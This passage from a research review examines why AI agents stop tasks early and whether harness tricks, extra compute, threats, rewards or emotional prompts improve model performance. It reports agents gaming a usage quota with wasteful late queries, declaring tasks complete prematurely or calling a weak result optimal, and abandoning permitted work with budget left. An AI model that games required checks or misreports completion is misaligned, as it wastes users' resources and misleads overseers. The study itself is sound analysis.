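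A plausible reason is that the cue gives the agent information about the goal, which helps it interpret its own score. An agent whose poems score 4 out of 10 cannot tell whether it has misunderstood the judge or the judge just gives low scores. If nothing it tries beats 4, stopping looks sensible. But once it knows that 9 is possible, the same plateau becomes evidence that it has misunderstood the judge.

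This would also explain a failure that Fulcrum reports. The group wrote a long addition to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the task, telling the agent to really try and explaining what that involves. The addition did not mention the particular task, and it did not improve performance. An agent that already believes it has found the best prompt can agree with such an instruction and still stop. Fulcrum gives no scores for this test and warns that a better version might work, so the result is weak evidence against general encouragement.

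The cue's author knew something about the task, which ordinary users often don't. Fulcrum did not report what happens when such a cue is false.

### Why insistence failed and a fresh agent helped

Fulcrum also varied what happened when an agent tried to finish. In the version closest to "don't give up", a "work harder" loop, the harness saved each final prompt the agent submitted and replied that it should work harder, think of new hypotheses and keep improving. In 13 of the 15 runs with 10,000 labels, the agent eventually answered that it had run out of ideas or reached the best possible result. It then kept replying to the messages but stopped using labels, with more than half of the budget left on average. One agent called a prompt with an average score of about 4.1 optimal.

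Claude Sonnet 5.5 reacted in much the same way to a more informative message in *OpenFrontiers*, on a very different task. Both agents came from the same developer, so other models may respond differently, as GPT-6.1-sol evidently did.

A stricter harness replaced the insistence with a quota, telling agents that the final evaluation would open only after they had spent 95% of their labels. They met the quota by requesting very large batches of scores late in the run for prompts they had already tested, which used up the budget but taught them little. Propensity rose almost to its maximum, while efficiency fell sharply. Any minimum amount of work, including the eight hours that OpenAI's mathematical prompt demanded, encourages this kind of waste if the agent has no further ideas.

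The two methods that scored highest with 10,000 labels, handoffs and frequent compaction, both gave the agent less of its own history to read. In a handoff, the harness ended the agent's session when it submitted and started a new agent in the same workspace. The new agent received the saved prompt, a summary by the previous agent and all the earlier results. In frequent compaction, the harness summarised the conversation every 40,000 tokens. A handoff helped even without the feasibility cue, and more with it.

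Neither method supplied a better argument for continuing, so the benefit must have come from what each removed or from the extra work that followed. Perhaps a model reasons less well as its conversation grows, which Fulcrum calls context rot. Or perhaps an agent that has written several times that nothing more is possible keeps producing text consistent with that conclusion. Telling it to work harder would then only lead it to defend the conclusion again, whereas a fresh agent has no earlier conclusion to defend.

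Fulcrum ran another test that bears on this choice. With a total of 1,000 labels, agents already used most of the budget, so there was little room to raise propensity. The harness instead used five agents in succession, telling each that it had only 200 labels and replacing it once it had used them. Scores still improved. With 100 labels in total, replacing the agent every 10 labels beat replacing it every 20, and both beat using a single agent. The harness replaced these agents because they had used up their labels, not because they had given up on the task, so an agent's earlier statements that it could get no further cannot fully explain the benefit of replacing it.

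Compaction also helped with a budget of 1,000 labels, and it left the stated allowance unchanged. So although a small allowance might make an agent think harder about each label, that would not explain the gain from compaction. In both cases the agents wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens for the same number of labels. Their scores rose about as much per token as those of an ordinary agent with the same prompt, but kept rising for longer. Fresh starts seem to have kept the agents thinking, so at least part of the gain comes from extra computation.

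All of this evidence comes from one research group's work on one small, artificial task, and the group calls its results an existence proof. It tried the feasibility cue on a second developer's model, but reports the handoff only for Opus 4.6. A more complicated harness, in which a manager agent distributed the budget among other agents, brought no improvement. The evidence therefore favours restarting with a short record of the work so far, but not more complicated harnesses in general.

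### Telling a model that a problem is probably unsolvable

If a hopeful statement can improve performance, a discouraging one might reduce it. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave seven open-weight models 313 solvable mathematics problems, from school to olympiad level, and 1,102 variants made unsolvable by a missing fact or a contradiction. Llama 3.1 8B calculated an answer even to a problem about how many licence plates have two different letters that must also be the same.

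The researchers compared three prompts. The first just asked for a solution, and the second also allowed the model to answer "unsolvable". The third was the same as the second except for an added sentence, "It is highly likely that the problem is unsolvable", so comparing those two isolates the sentence's effect. The added sentence made the models correctly reject unsolvable problems more often. On solvable problems, where it was misleading, it had only a slight effect, and the models rarely gave up.

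This result counts against the idea that models simply adopt whatever the prompt claims about feasibility, but it may not extend to research problems. A model that solves a school problem in a few lines has refuted the cue by the end of its answer. A conjecture's reputation for difficulty takes much longer to refute, so an agent that stops after a minute won't find the evidence that it should have continued.

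Xiros and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was really unsolvable, and a "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model's answer would treat it as unsolvable. On unsolvable problems, the discouraging prompt changed only the verbalization probe's prediction in 27% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, and only the knowledge probe's prediction in 8% to 13%. It changed both in 7% to 20%. They conclude that the prompt mainly affects whether a model's answer treats a problem as solvable, and leaves the model's internal assessment largely the same.

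The conclusion is reasonable but depends on what the knowledge probe measures. The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, so it shows that the model contains information about solvability, but not that the model uses this information as a belief. The probe was also fairly inaccurate for some models, with scores ranging from 0.66 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then changed the models' internal activity directly. In the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a strong push towards "unsolvable" made the model abandon about 60% to 80% of a sample of solvable problems, compared with about 1% normally. This shows that an internal state can make a model give up on problems within its ability. The same kind of push had no effect on how often the Llama and Gemma models gave up, so the states these probes detect do not control the decision in every model.

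When a user writes "this is solvable", the model may change its answer without changing its assessment of whether the task can be done. In Fulcrum's result, the cue changed the work itself and not only the wording, since the hidden judge scored poems and never saw what the agent claimed about its progress. When a task has no independent score, a user cannot easily tell whether a cue has changed the work or only removed the option of admitting failure.

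### Agents that carry on for too long

Evidence from other tasks suggests the opposite, that agents should have stopped sooner. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five leading models. They then replayed each run up to every step and asked the same model how much more budget it would need. The model could also answer that success was now impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that required several searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse.

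In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping each run when the model first output "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the models occasionally gave that answer in runs that were about to succeed.

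Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, try to reduce the same waste by using a model's internal activity in the first few rounds to predict failure and stop runs that look hopeless. A setting controls how many of the runs that would have succeeded must be allowed to finish. Both problems occur in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), where agents try to turn a model's abilities into cheap reusable tools. In 21 of 60 runs, the budget ran out before the agent had handed in its work, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared the task complete too early. Letting the agents that ran out of budget continue helped some of them substantially, but most still fell short of what the underlying model could do directly.

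The contrast with *OpenFrontiers* is partly due to method. Lin and colleagues asked models for a forecast, whereas Yao and colleagues observed when agents stopped, and a model may forecast success and then stop anyway. The models also differ, and the puzzles in *BAGEN* allowed only 2,500 tokens, too few for an agent to give up after a long effort. But the tasks themselves may matter most, because a box-pushing puzzle looks solvable and a famous conjecture does not. If a model judges its chances more by how a task looks than by its own progress, it will be too optimistic about the puzzle and too pessimistic about the conjecture. Nobody has tested this by giving the same models both kinds of task.

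*BAGEN* suggests that such expectations are easy to change. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on examples to judge whether a run of the box-pushing puzzle would succeed, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They infer that the model already had the ability and lacked only the right form of answer. The training may instead have taught it facts about that puzzle. In related tests, models trained to estimate budgets on one task kept at most 36% of their reward when they moved to another.

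### Possible causes of early stopping

The experiments above show that early stopping is common in some models and that a harness can partly correct it, but they give less evidence about its cause. The harness is not the main cause in *OpenFrontiers*, because the four open-weight models worked far longer than Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Code. The difference must come from the models or their default settings.

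Accumulated context is the cause with the most direct experimental support, because the agents did more work when Fulcrum deliberately changed it. But it can explain only stops that come late in a run. Claude's median closed-book run in *OpenFrontiers* lasted about 18 seconds, which is hardly enough time to build up a long conversation.

Pessimism about the task fits those very short runs better, but the evidence for it is indirect. Fulcrum showed that a cue that the task can be done improves an agent's work, but it did not show that the cue keeps the agent from stopping. Yao and colleagues removed the lines that revealed a problem's status, but a model could still recognise a well-known conjecture from its statement. A direct test would be to tell half of the agents that each problem had been solved and change nothing else. This would reveal none of the mathematics, and if the informed agents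 worked for longer, the belief would be the cause.

One popular conjecture is that models stop early because they were trained on short tasks. Developers train models on problems that they can check automatically, and if most of these take minutes, a model may learn to finish in minutes whatever the limit. Fulcrum's agents used a smaller share of their labels when they had more, which is consistent with this. But they also used more labels in total, so they cannot have learned simply to stop after a fixed length of run. Another conjecture is that early stopping comes from penalties for length. Long answers cost money and frustrate users, so a developer has reason to reward short ones in training, and a model might extend that preference to tasks where it does harm. None of these experiments varied the length of the training tasks or the size of a penalty. Researchers could do so by training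 two copies of an open-weight model that differ only in one of these factors.

Models may also have learned caution. If a developer punishes invented proofs during training, the model learns that admitting failure is safer than submitting something doubtful. This habit would be hard to remove without also encouraging false claims. An agent trained this way would produce few proof files when left alone, as Claude did. But so would an agent that never attempted the problem, so we can't tell from the number of files which happened.

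Stopping early may often be a sound decision. Most of the extra hours in *OpenFrontiers* produced nothing, as did most of the forced continuations in *AutoformBench*. A user who pays for every token might prefer an agent that stops after three minutes and solves two problems to one that runs all night and solves seven. Stopping early is harder to defend in the live-web runs, where the agents gave up before making a search that would probably have succeeded.

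## How much of the gain is extra computation

An agent sent back to work spends more tokens and gets more chances to be right. Either could raise its score, whatever the message said. A user who types "don't give up" ten times before getting a correct answer might have done as well by asking the original question ten times.

### What ten tries are worth

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability p whenever it starts from scratch. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

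1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If pushing the model ten times on such a problem also succeeds 40% of the time, the gain is no larger than retrying alone would produce.

The formula counts a success only if something picks out the right answer. A proof checker can do that, but a user who can't recognise a correct solution has ten answers, most or all of them wrong.

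The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the chance that at least one of k independent attempts solves a single problem. It overestimates the score on a whole benchmark if p is the average across problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 512 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to each of 120 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. On average, 10.3% of single answers were right. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, 16 attempts would have solved 82% of them. In fact 16 attempts solved 31%, and reaching 62% took 256, because the model solves some problems often and others almost never. The gain from retrying therefore has to be measured with fresh attempts at the same problems, not calculated from the average score.

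### Raising the budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which recent models could use up to 50 million tokens on each narrow hacking task. On about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after passing 10 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of points with every doubling of the budget, so each further gain took about twice as many tokens as the one before. An average run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10.

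AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task is roughly proportional to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. This helps explain why leading models managed 14-hour cyber tasks with 50 million tokens but only 2-hour ones with 2.5 million. On a tight budget, agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks first, so a message that merely keeps an agent going should help most on those tasks.

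Outside cybersecurity, the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting token budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, a limit of 5 million tokens improved results by about 22%. But some published software tests already allow far more than 1 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no gain on software beyond the largest budgets in common use.

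The same experiment shows how much a neutral push helps. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one the harness prompted it to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In half of the runs, the harness told the model only that its answer had been saved, while in the other half it told the model whether the answer was right. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

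| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, told if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K → 5M | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16K → 10M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
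| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |

The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

Inviting the model to continue, without giving it feedback, raised scores by 5 to 13 points. Much of this gain may come just from retrying, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or only the last submission, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the first three or four submissions produced 90% of the improvement.

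The runs in which the model was told whether each answer was right measure how much a user helps by pushing only when the model is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback raised the gain from 9 points to 25. The invitation to continue was the same in both conditions, so the extra 16 points came from the feedback.

### Why it matters whether an agent can check its work

AISI observes that extra computation helps most when an agent can test its work, for example by running its code or trying its exploit. The agent can then detect failures, often find their cause, and keep a version that works, so more attempts can only add successes. Without a test, the agent may replace a right answer with a wrong one on its next attempt and be unable to tell.

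The results on HealthBench fit this explanation. Its tasks are medical conversations that a grader scores against criteria written by physicians, and the model has no tools and nothing to run. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. In the runs without feedback, they often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent can execute the program it is repairing, the models tended to keep a correct answer once they found one.

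Still, the ability to check cannot be the whole explanation. The models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, yet a larger budget raised their scores by about 8 points without any feedback. Feedback on whether an answer was right is itself an outside check, but it made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the models could already run code, which may have left less for the feedback to add.

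### Fresh attempts, revision and longer runs

A user can use extra tokens by letting one run continue, starting several fresh ones, or asking the model to revise its answer. "Try again" in the same conversation is a request for revision. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, concluded that the models of that time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. They also asked researchers to compare any self-correction method with drawing several answers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a gain came from revision or from extra attempts.

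Newer models write long private reasoning and often catch mistakes within it, so the old result might no longer hold. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AIME problems and programming tasks. It compared having a model answer the same question several times from scratch with having it answer up to eight times in a chain, with the message "Please re-answer" between rounds. On the AIME problems, the most common of the fresh answers was used as the final answer. For the same number of answers, the fresh attempts did better. A longer message on the AIME problems, asking the model to find and fix problems in its previous response, did worse than "Please re-answer", and with the Qwen3 models accuracy sometimes fell from round to round.

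Gu and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the gap. Choosing the most common answer from the chain as well did not close it. The length of the conversation did not explain it either, because accuracy stayed at around 62% when up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code preceded a programming task. However, the models reasoned much less once they could see earlier answers. With its previous solutions in view, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually averaged under 2,000 tokens of reasoning per task. Solutions within a chain also resembled each other more than independent ones did. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth solutions, although the harness kept reporting that it failed the same test. On short tasks, at least, a model's own earlier answers seem to hurt its performance more than the amount of text does, which may also help explain why Fulcrum's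 fresh agents outperformed agents that it told to work harder.

The comparison is not quite fair to revision, though, because the model reasoned less in each round of revision, so the same number of fresh attempts used more computation. By contrast, *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that revision beat voting among fresh answers by 6.6 to 8.9 points when both methods had to use the same number of tokens, between 2,000 and 16,000 per question. That result covers one model and one set of science questions. One plausible reading of the two studies is that revision works if the model actually uses the tokens, but that just asking it to answer again does not make it use them.

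Revision also improves when the feedback contains information. Once Gu and colleagues showed the models the errors from every test, including tests that are normally hidden, repeated revision caught up with fresh attempts for two of the three models. *ReAPO* (2026) compares fresh attempts at AIME problems with pairs of attempts, in which a small Qwen model tries again after a verifier reports a failure. The pairs needed about 1.7 times fewer answers to match the success rate of 2,048 fresh attempts. With only a handful of answers, fresh attempts were slightly better.

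Opening a new conversation is usually at least as good as telling the model to try again, if the user has nothing else to tell it. Long agentic tasks are the likely exception, because a new run loses the files and partial results of the last one. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among separate runs worked best on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and worst on tasks where the agent builds something gradually.

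### Making a model think for longer

A harness can also push a model before it has answered. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a model on 1,000 worked solutions. Whenever the model tried to finish reasoning, the harness blocked the ending and added the word "Wait", and the model continued, often checking its work. The word contains no information about the problem, so the intervention is almost purely pressure to keep reasoning. It raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two of the test's 30 problems.

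The later paper *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in *s1* to the shorter runs, where the harness lowered the model's score by cutting it off early. Adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects, with a fourth "Wait" raising accuracy and a fifth lowering it. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the intervention many times, and Gu and colleagues cite their finding that the gains stop as the reasoning gets longer.

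*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) shows that inserting "Wait" by rule can make a model much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues forced the word into the answers of Qwen3-4B-Base at places where a reasoning model might pause, such as just after a formula. Accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under another rule, all 282 answers that received six or more insertions were wrong. A further-trained version of the same model uses "Wait" nearly six times per answer and scores about twice as high as the base model. So the benefit does not come from how often the word appears.

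### A few words that matter

That further training was reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for correct final answers. It raised the score on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find out what had changed, Zhang and colleagues had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed. They differed at about 4% of positions. The substitutions raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

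Forcing the base model to start its answers with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its score to 13.2%, which recovered about 35% of the gain. This is good evidence that a few words with no mathematical content can bring out ability that a model already has. It makes the practitioners' claim more plausible, since an encouraging message might also work by changing how an answer begins. But the researchers forced the word into the model's own answer and did not test whether a user's message could have the same effect.

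The experiment also does not separate the effect of wording from that of extra computation. Borrowing 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the average length of an answer, from 3,200 tokens for the base model to about 6,200. The gain from training shrinks as the number of attempts grows. With 256 tries per problem, the base model solved 62% of the problems and the trained one 61%. For this pair of models, training made success on the first try much more likely, but someone with a verifier and enough attempts could have got just as many solutions from the base model.

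### When more effort adds nothing

Extra computation does not always help. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that had silently broken and returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents recognised the results as useless at least 97% of the time, but mostly went on searching. When the prompt stated a limit of 8 actions, the smaller open-weight models tended to answer on their last action. With a limit of 16, they made roughly twice as many calls to the broken tool, and their success rate did not improve.

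The improvement came from making the agent stop searching rather than pushing it to continue. The researchers had the harness withdraw the search tool after five useless results in a row, so the agent had to answer from what it knew. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and, when forced to answer, got 114 right. When it kept the tool, it answered only one of the 284. Persistence helps in other versions of the test, where the tool recovers after one to three failures, so neither always persisting nor always stopping at the first failure is a good general rule.

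A model may also keep using a weak strategy when given a larger budget. *Agent in a Bottle* repeated the 21 runs that had exhausted their budget, this time without a cut-off. Across all 60 runs, the number that did worse than the same model answering directly fell only from 48 to 47.

That count understates how much the extra tokens helped. It includes the other 39 runs, which had ended voluntarily and kept their original results, and it doesn't capture runs that improved a great deal but still fell short of the direct score. Claude Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing, and passed its direct score. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on all three tasks, but on judging whether products match a shopper's search, it still reached only about half of its direct score. Chance also affected the results, because these were new runs and not continuations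 of the old ones. Some of the runs that had stopped voluntarily had failed for reasons that a larger budget could not have fixed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saw the first 49 lines of a file that held millions, treated them as the whole workload and declared the task complete.

Writing more can even lower a model's score. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) gave 31 models 1,485 standard test questions and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Asking for short answers, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics, raised the large models' accuracy on these questions by 26 points and lowered the small models' by 3. Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes on these questions because they write long answers.

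His selection of questions probably exaggerates the effect. He chose questions that large models had done badly on with the ordinary prompt, and some of those failures will have been accidents of wording that any change of prompt might fix. The models were also older and lacked the long private reasoning of current systems. Brevity didn't help on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The large models fell slightly further behind there, perhaps because they needed the extra words to connect sentences in the passage.

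## Threats, rewards and emotional appeals

A user can also push a model through tone alone. A threat such as "Get this right or I will punch you" gives the model no extra time and no evidence that the task can be done. In May 2025 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said on the All-In podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", and mentioned physical violence and kidnapping. Search Engine Journal's *Researchers Test If Sergey Brin’s Threat Prompts Improve AI Accuracy* quotes him as adding that people feel weird about this, so they don't really talk about it. He presented the claim as common experience, not as an experimental result.

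### EmotionPrompt and its 115% gain

Two years earlier, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a gentler version of the idea, called EmotionPrompt. The researchers added one of eleven sentences to ordinary prompts and gave them to six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. One sentence was "This is very important to my career". Others warned the model ("You'd better be sure") or encouraged it to believe in its abilities. The researchers reported a relative improvement of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple tasks, and 115% on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

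The second figure, 115%, makes the improvement look larger than it was. It is the average of two relative gains on BIG-Bench, scored on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. With prompts written by people, the average score rose from 10.16 to 11.92, a relative gain of 17%. With prompts generated by a program, it rose from 2.39 to 7.47, a relative gain of 213%. That percentage is so large because the starting score was close to guessing. The increase was about 5 points, and the models still scored lower than they had with plain prompts written by people.

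Both gains also depend on choosing the best of the eleven sentences after seeing the scores, which favours sentences that scored well by chance. Averaged over all eleven, the score with human-written BIG-Bench prompts rose by less than half a point, to 10.61. On Instruction Induction, the average gain was a third of a point when the prompt contained no worked examples and two points when it did. Without examples, the sentences on average slightly lowered the score of GPT-4, the strongest of the six models.

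Several of the sentences are not purely emotional appeals. One only asks for a confidence score between 0 and 1. The most successful one on BIG-Bench asks for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the model's reasons, then mentions the user's career. Asking for reasons can improve an answer by making the model write out more of its reasoning, so the mention of the user's career may have contributed nothing.

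Emotional wording sometimes changed how much a model claimed, or how firmly. Li and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to draw out false answers. Adding "You'd better be sure" raised the share of truthful answers from 77% to 99% for one model, Vicuna, but the share of informative answers fell from 32% to zero because the model avoided false claims by giving noncommittal answers. In one GPT-4 answer, the emotional wording had the opposite effect, producing words like "completely" where the plain prompt had produced "generally". Neither change is evidence that the model had more knowledge.

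### The Wharton test

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested Brin's claim directly in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), using five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. They gave the models 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and 100 multiple-choice engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The GPQA Diamond questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and are hard even for people with doctorates in the subject.

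The researchers compared nine prompts, including the plain question. Four threatened, respectively, to punch the model, report it to HR, kick a puppy, and shut the model down unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. The shutdown threat looked like a forwarded email. Two prompts offered tips, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion. One reused the line about the user's career. The last told the model to imagine it was an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had died for not checking their work, and that a good answer would earn $1 billion.

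On average, neither threats nor rewards made a meaningful difference. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, which gave 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA Diamond and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro, or about 335,000 in total.

There were some exceptions. Comparing eight altered prompts with the plain one in five models gives 40 comparisons per benchmark. Five of these were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond and ten on MMLU-Pro, and all but one of the fifteen involved one of the two Gemini models. Some of the differences were losses, because the Gemini models sometimes responded to the forwarded email and never answered the question. The only notable gain came from the cancer story, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by almost 10 points. Besides appealing to emotion, that story assigns the model an expert role and hints that it should check its work.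 No other model gained nearly as much from it.

### Large swings on single questions

Accuracy on individual questions changed much more than the averages did. On GPQA Diamond, altering the prompt raised a model's accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on some questions and lowered it by up to 28 on others. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest loss was 35. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

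These swings are compatible with an average effect of zero because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly half the time, and a threat raises its accuracy to 80% on one and lowers it to 20% on the other. Its average accuracy is still 50%. A user with a new question, who cannot tell which way the threat will work, has the same 50% chance of a correct answer with or without it. To find out whether the threat helps, the user would have to ask the question many times with both prompts and check the responses against the correct answer, and a user who has the correct answer doesn't need the threat.

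In this example, the threat would offer no advantage even to a user with a verifier, an independent check of correctness. A user who tried each prompt once and kept any answer that passed would succeed 90% of the time on the first question and 60% on the second, an average of 75%. Asking the plain question twice would also succeed 75% of the time.

Chance could also account for many of the swings. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its score over 25 attempts will typically be off by about 10 points in either direction, and the difference between two such scores by about 14. A difference of 36 points or more would occur by chance about once in 65 comparisons. The GPQA Diamond test involved 7,920 single-question comparisons (198 questions, eight altered prompts and five models). Scores on many questions will have varied less, because the model nearly always got them right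 or nearly always got them wrong. Even so, prompts with no effect would probably have produced a few swings of this size. The largest swings are therefore poor evidence that the prompts had an effect, though some of the observed swings may be real.

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the effects of emotional prompts are partly predictable. The researchers tested a model on a large set of training questions, with opening sentences that each expressed one of six emotions, and recorded whether its answers were correct. They then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each new question from the question's content. Across five benchmarks, the program's choices gave modest gains that were more consistent than those from any fixed emotion. But the method requires many questions with known answers, and the researchers did not try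 the same selection with six neutral sentences, so the program may have learned which wording suits which question, whether or not the wording is emotional.

### Rude, polite and upset users

Rudeness appeared to help GPT-4o in *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). Dobariya and Kumar gave the model 50 multiple-choice questions with openings that ranged from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 80.8% with the politest openings to 84.8% with the rudest. With no opening, it was 82.2%.

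A difference of 4 percentage points on a 50-question test is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar found the difference statistically significant, but they calculated significance across repeated runs of the same questions. Their result suggests that the difference would recur on those 50 questions, but gives much less reason to expect it on others.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tried openings from the same study on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, with 1,446 questions in six subjects. The advantage of rudeness disappeared. The models did worse with the very rude opening than with a neutral or very polite one in 27 of 36 comparisons, but the differences were small, and the largest was around 3 points, in philosophy. Only 4 of all 54 comparisons of tone were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. When the researchers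 pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, no difference exceeded 2 points. Rudeness therefore probably doesn't help, and any harm it does to accuracy is slight.

Zhao and colleagues found similarly small effects when they opened prompts with a sentence, sometimes mildly rude, that expressed the user's feelings. They tested happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise on six benchmarks. On school mathematics, a DeepSeek model scored 94.97% without an emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one. On medical questions, raising the intensity, for example from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry", made little further difference. The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

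Emotion lowered accuracy more when it ran through the whole problem, apparently because a model can ignore a separate emotional sentence more easily than it can extract a problem from emotional text. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) rewrote mathematics and science questions in an emotional voice. In one example, a student rants about a teacher while asking what mark he needs on a final exam. Across eighteen models, the rewriting lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, although checks found that it almost always preserved the numbers. Translating the questions back into neutral language recovered most of the loss, and unemotional paraphrases caused none. Zhao and colleagues also found that rewording a mathematics question lowered accuracy more than adding an emotional sentence to it.

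Tone has a larger measured effect when the test scores the quality of a reply rather than its correctness. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) found that politeness raised average response quality by up to 11%. But their score includes toxicity, readability and conciseness, so a model that just answers polite messages more pleasantly would score higher. The best tone was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish.

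### What multiple-choice questions leave out

Most of these results come from short questions with one correct answer, where a model has little opportunity to stop early. Both studies of rudeness told the models to reply with a single letter and not to explain. If a threat works by keeping an agent at a task for three hours instead of three minutes, such a test would not show the effect. Meincke and colleagues list their reliance on academic benchmarks as a limitation. The models they tested, released in 2024 and 2025, are also well behind the current ones. No controlled test of threats or rewards on the leading models of 2026 appears to be public.

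In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to ordinary use, but on models of the same generation as Wharton's. They gave five models more than 1,300 small tasks, including coding, summarising and creative writing. Some prompts began with a promise of $1,000, a threat of punishment, an appeal to guilt or some encouragement. Others told the model that the task was meaningless or that there was no point in trying hard. Each model also rated its own motivation from 0 to 100, and another model scored the work.

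Every motivating message raised the models' reported motivation. The effects on the work were mixed, and varied with the model and the message. Gains were usually larger in the judge's rating of effort than in overall performance. The threat of losing money was the most effective message, producing longer answers in all the models and a greater improvement than a promised reward in all but one. This gives some support to Brin's claim, but longer answers give the model more room to reason and may also raise a judge's ratings. The comparison with the plain prompt therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the threat.

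The discouraging messages worked much more reliably, lowering effort, length and overall performance. This may have little to do with motivation, because a model that does less after reading that there is no point in trying hard may simply be following an instruction. But in Xiros and colleagues' study, models rarely gave up on solvable mathematics problems after reading that they were probably unsolvable. That message didn't suggest trying less hard, and the problems had definite answers.

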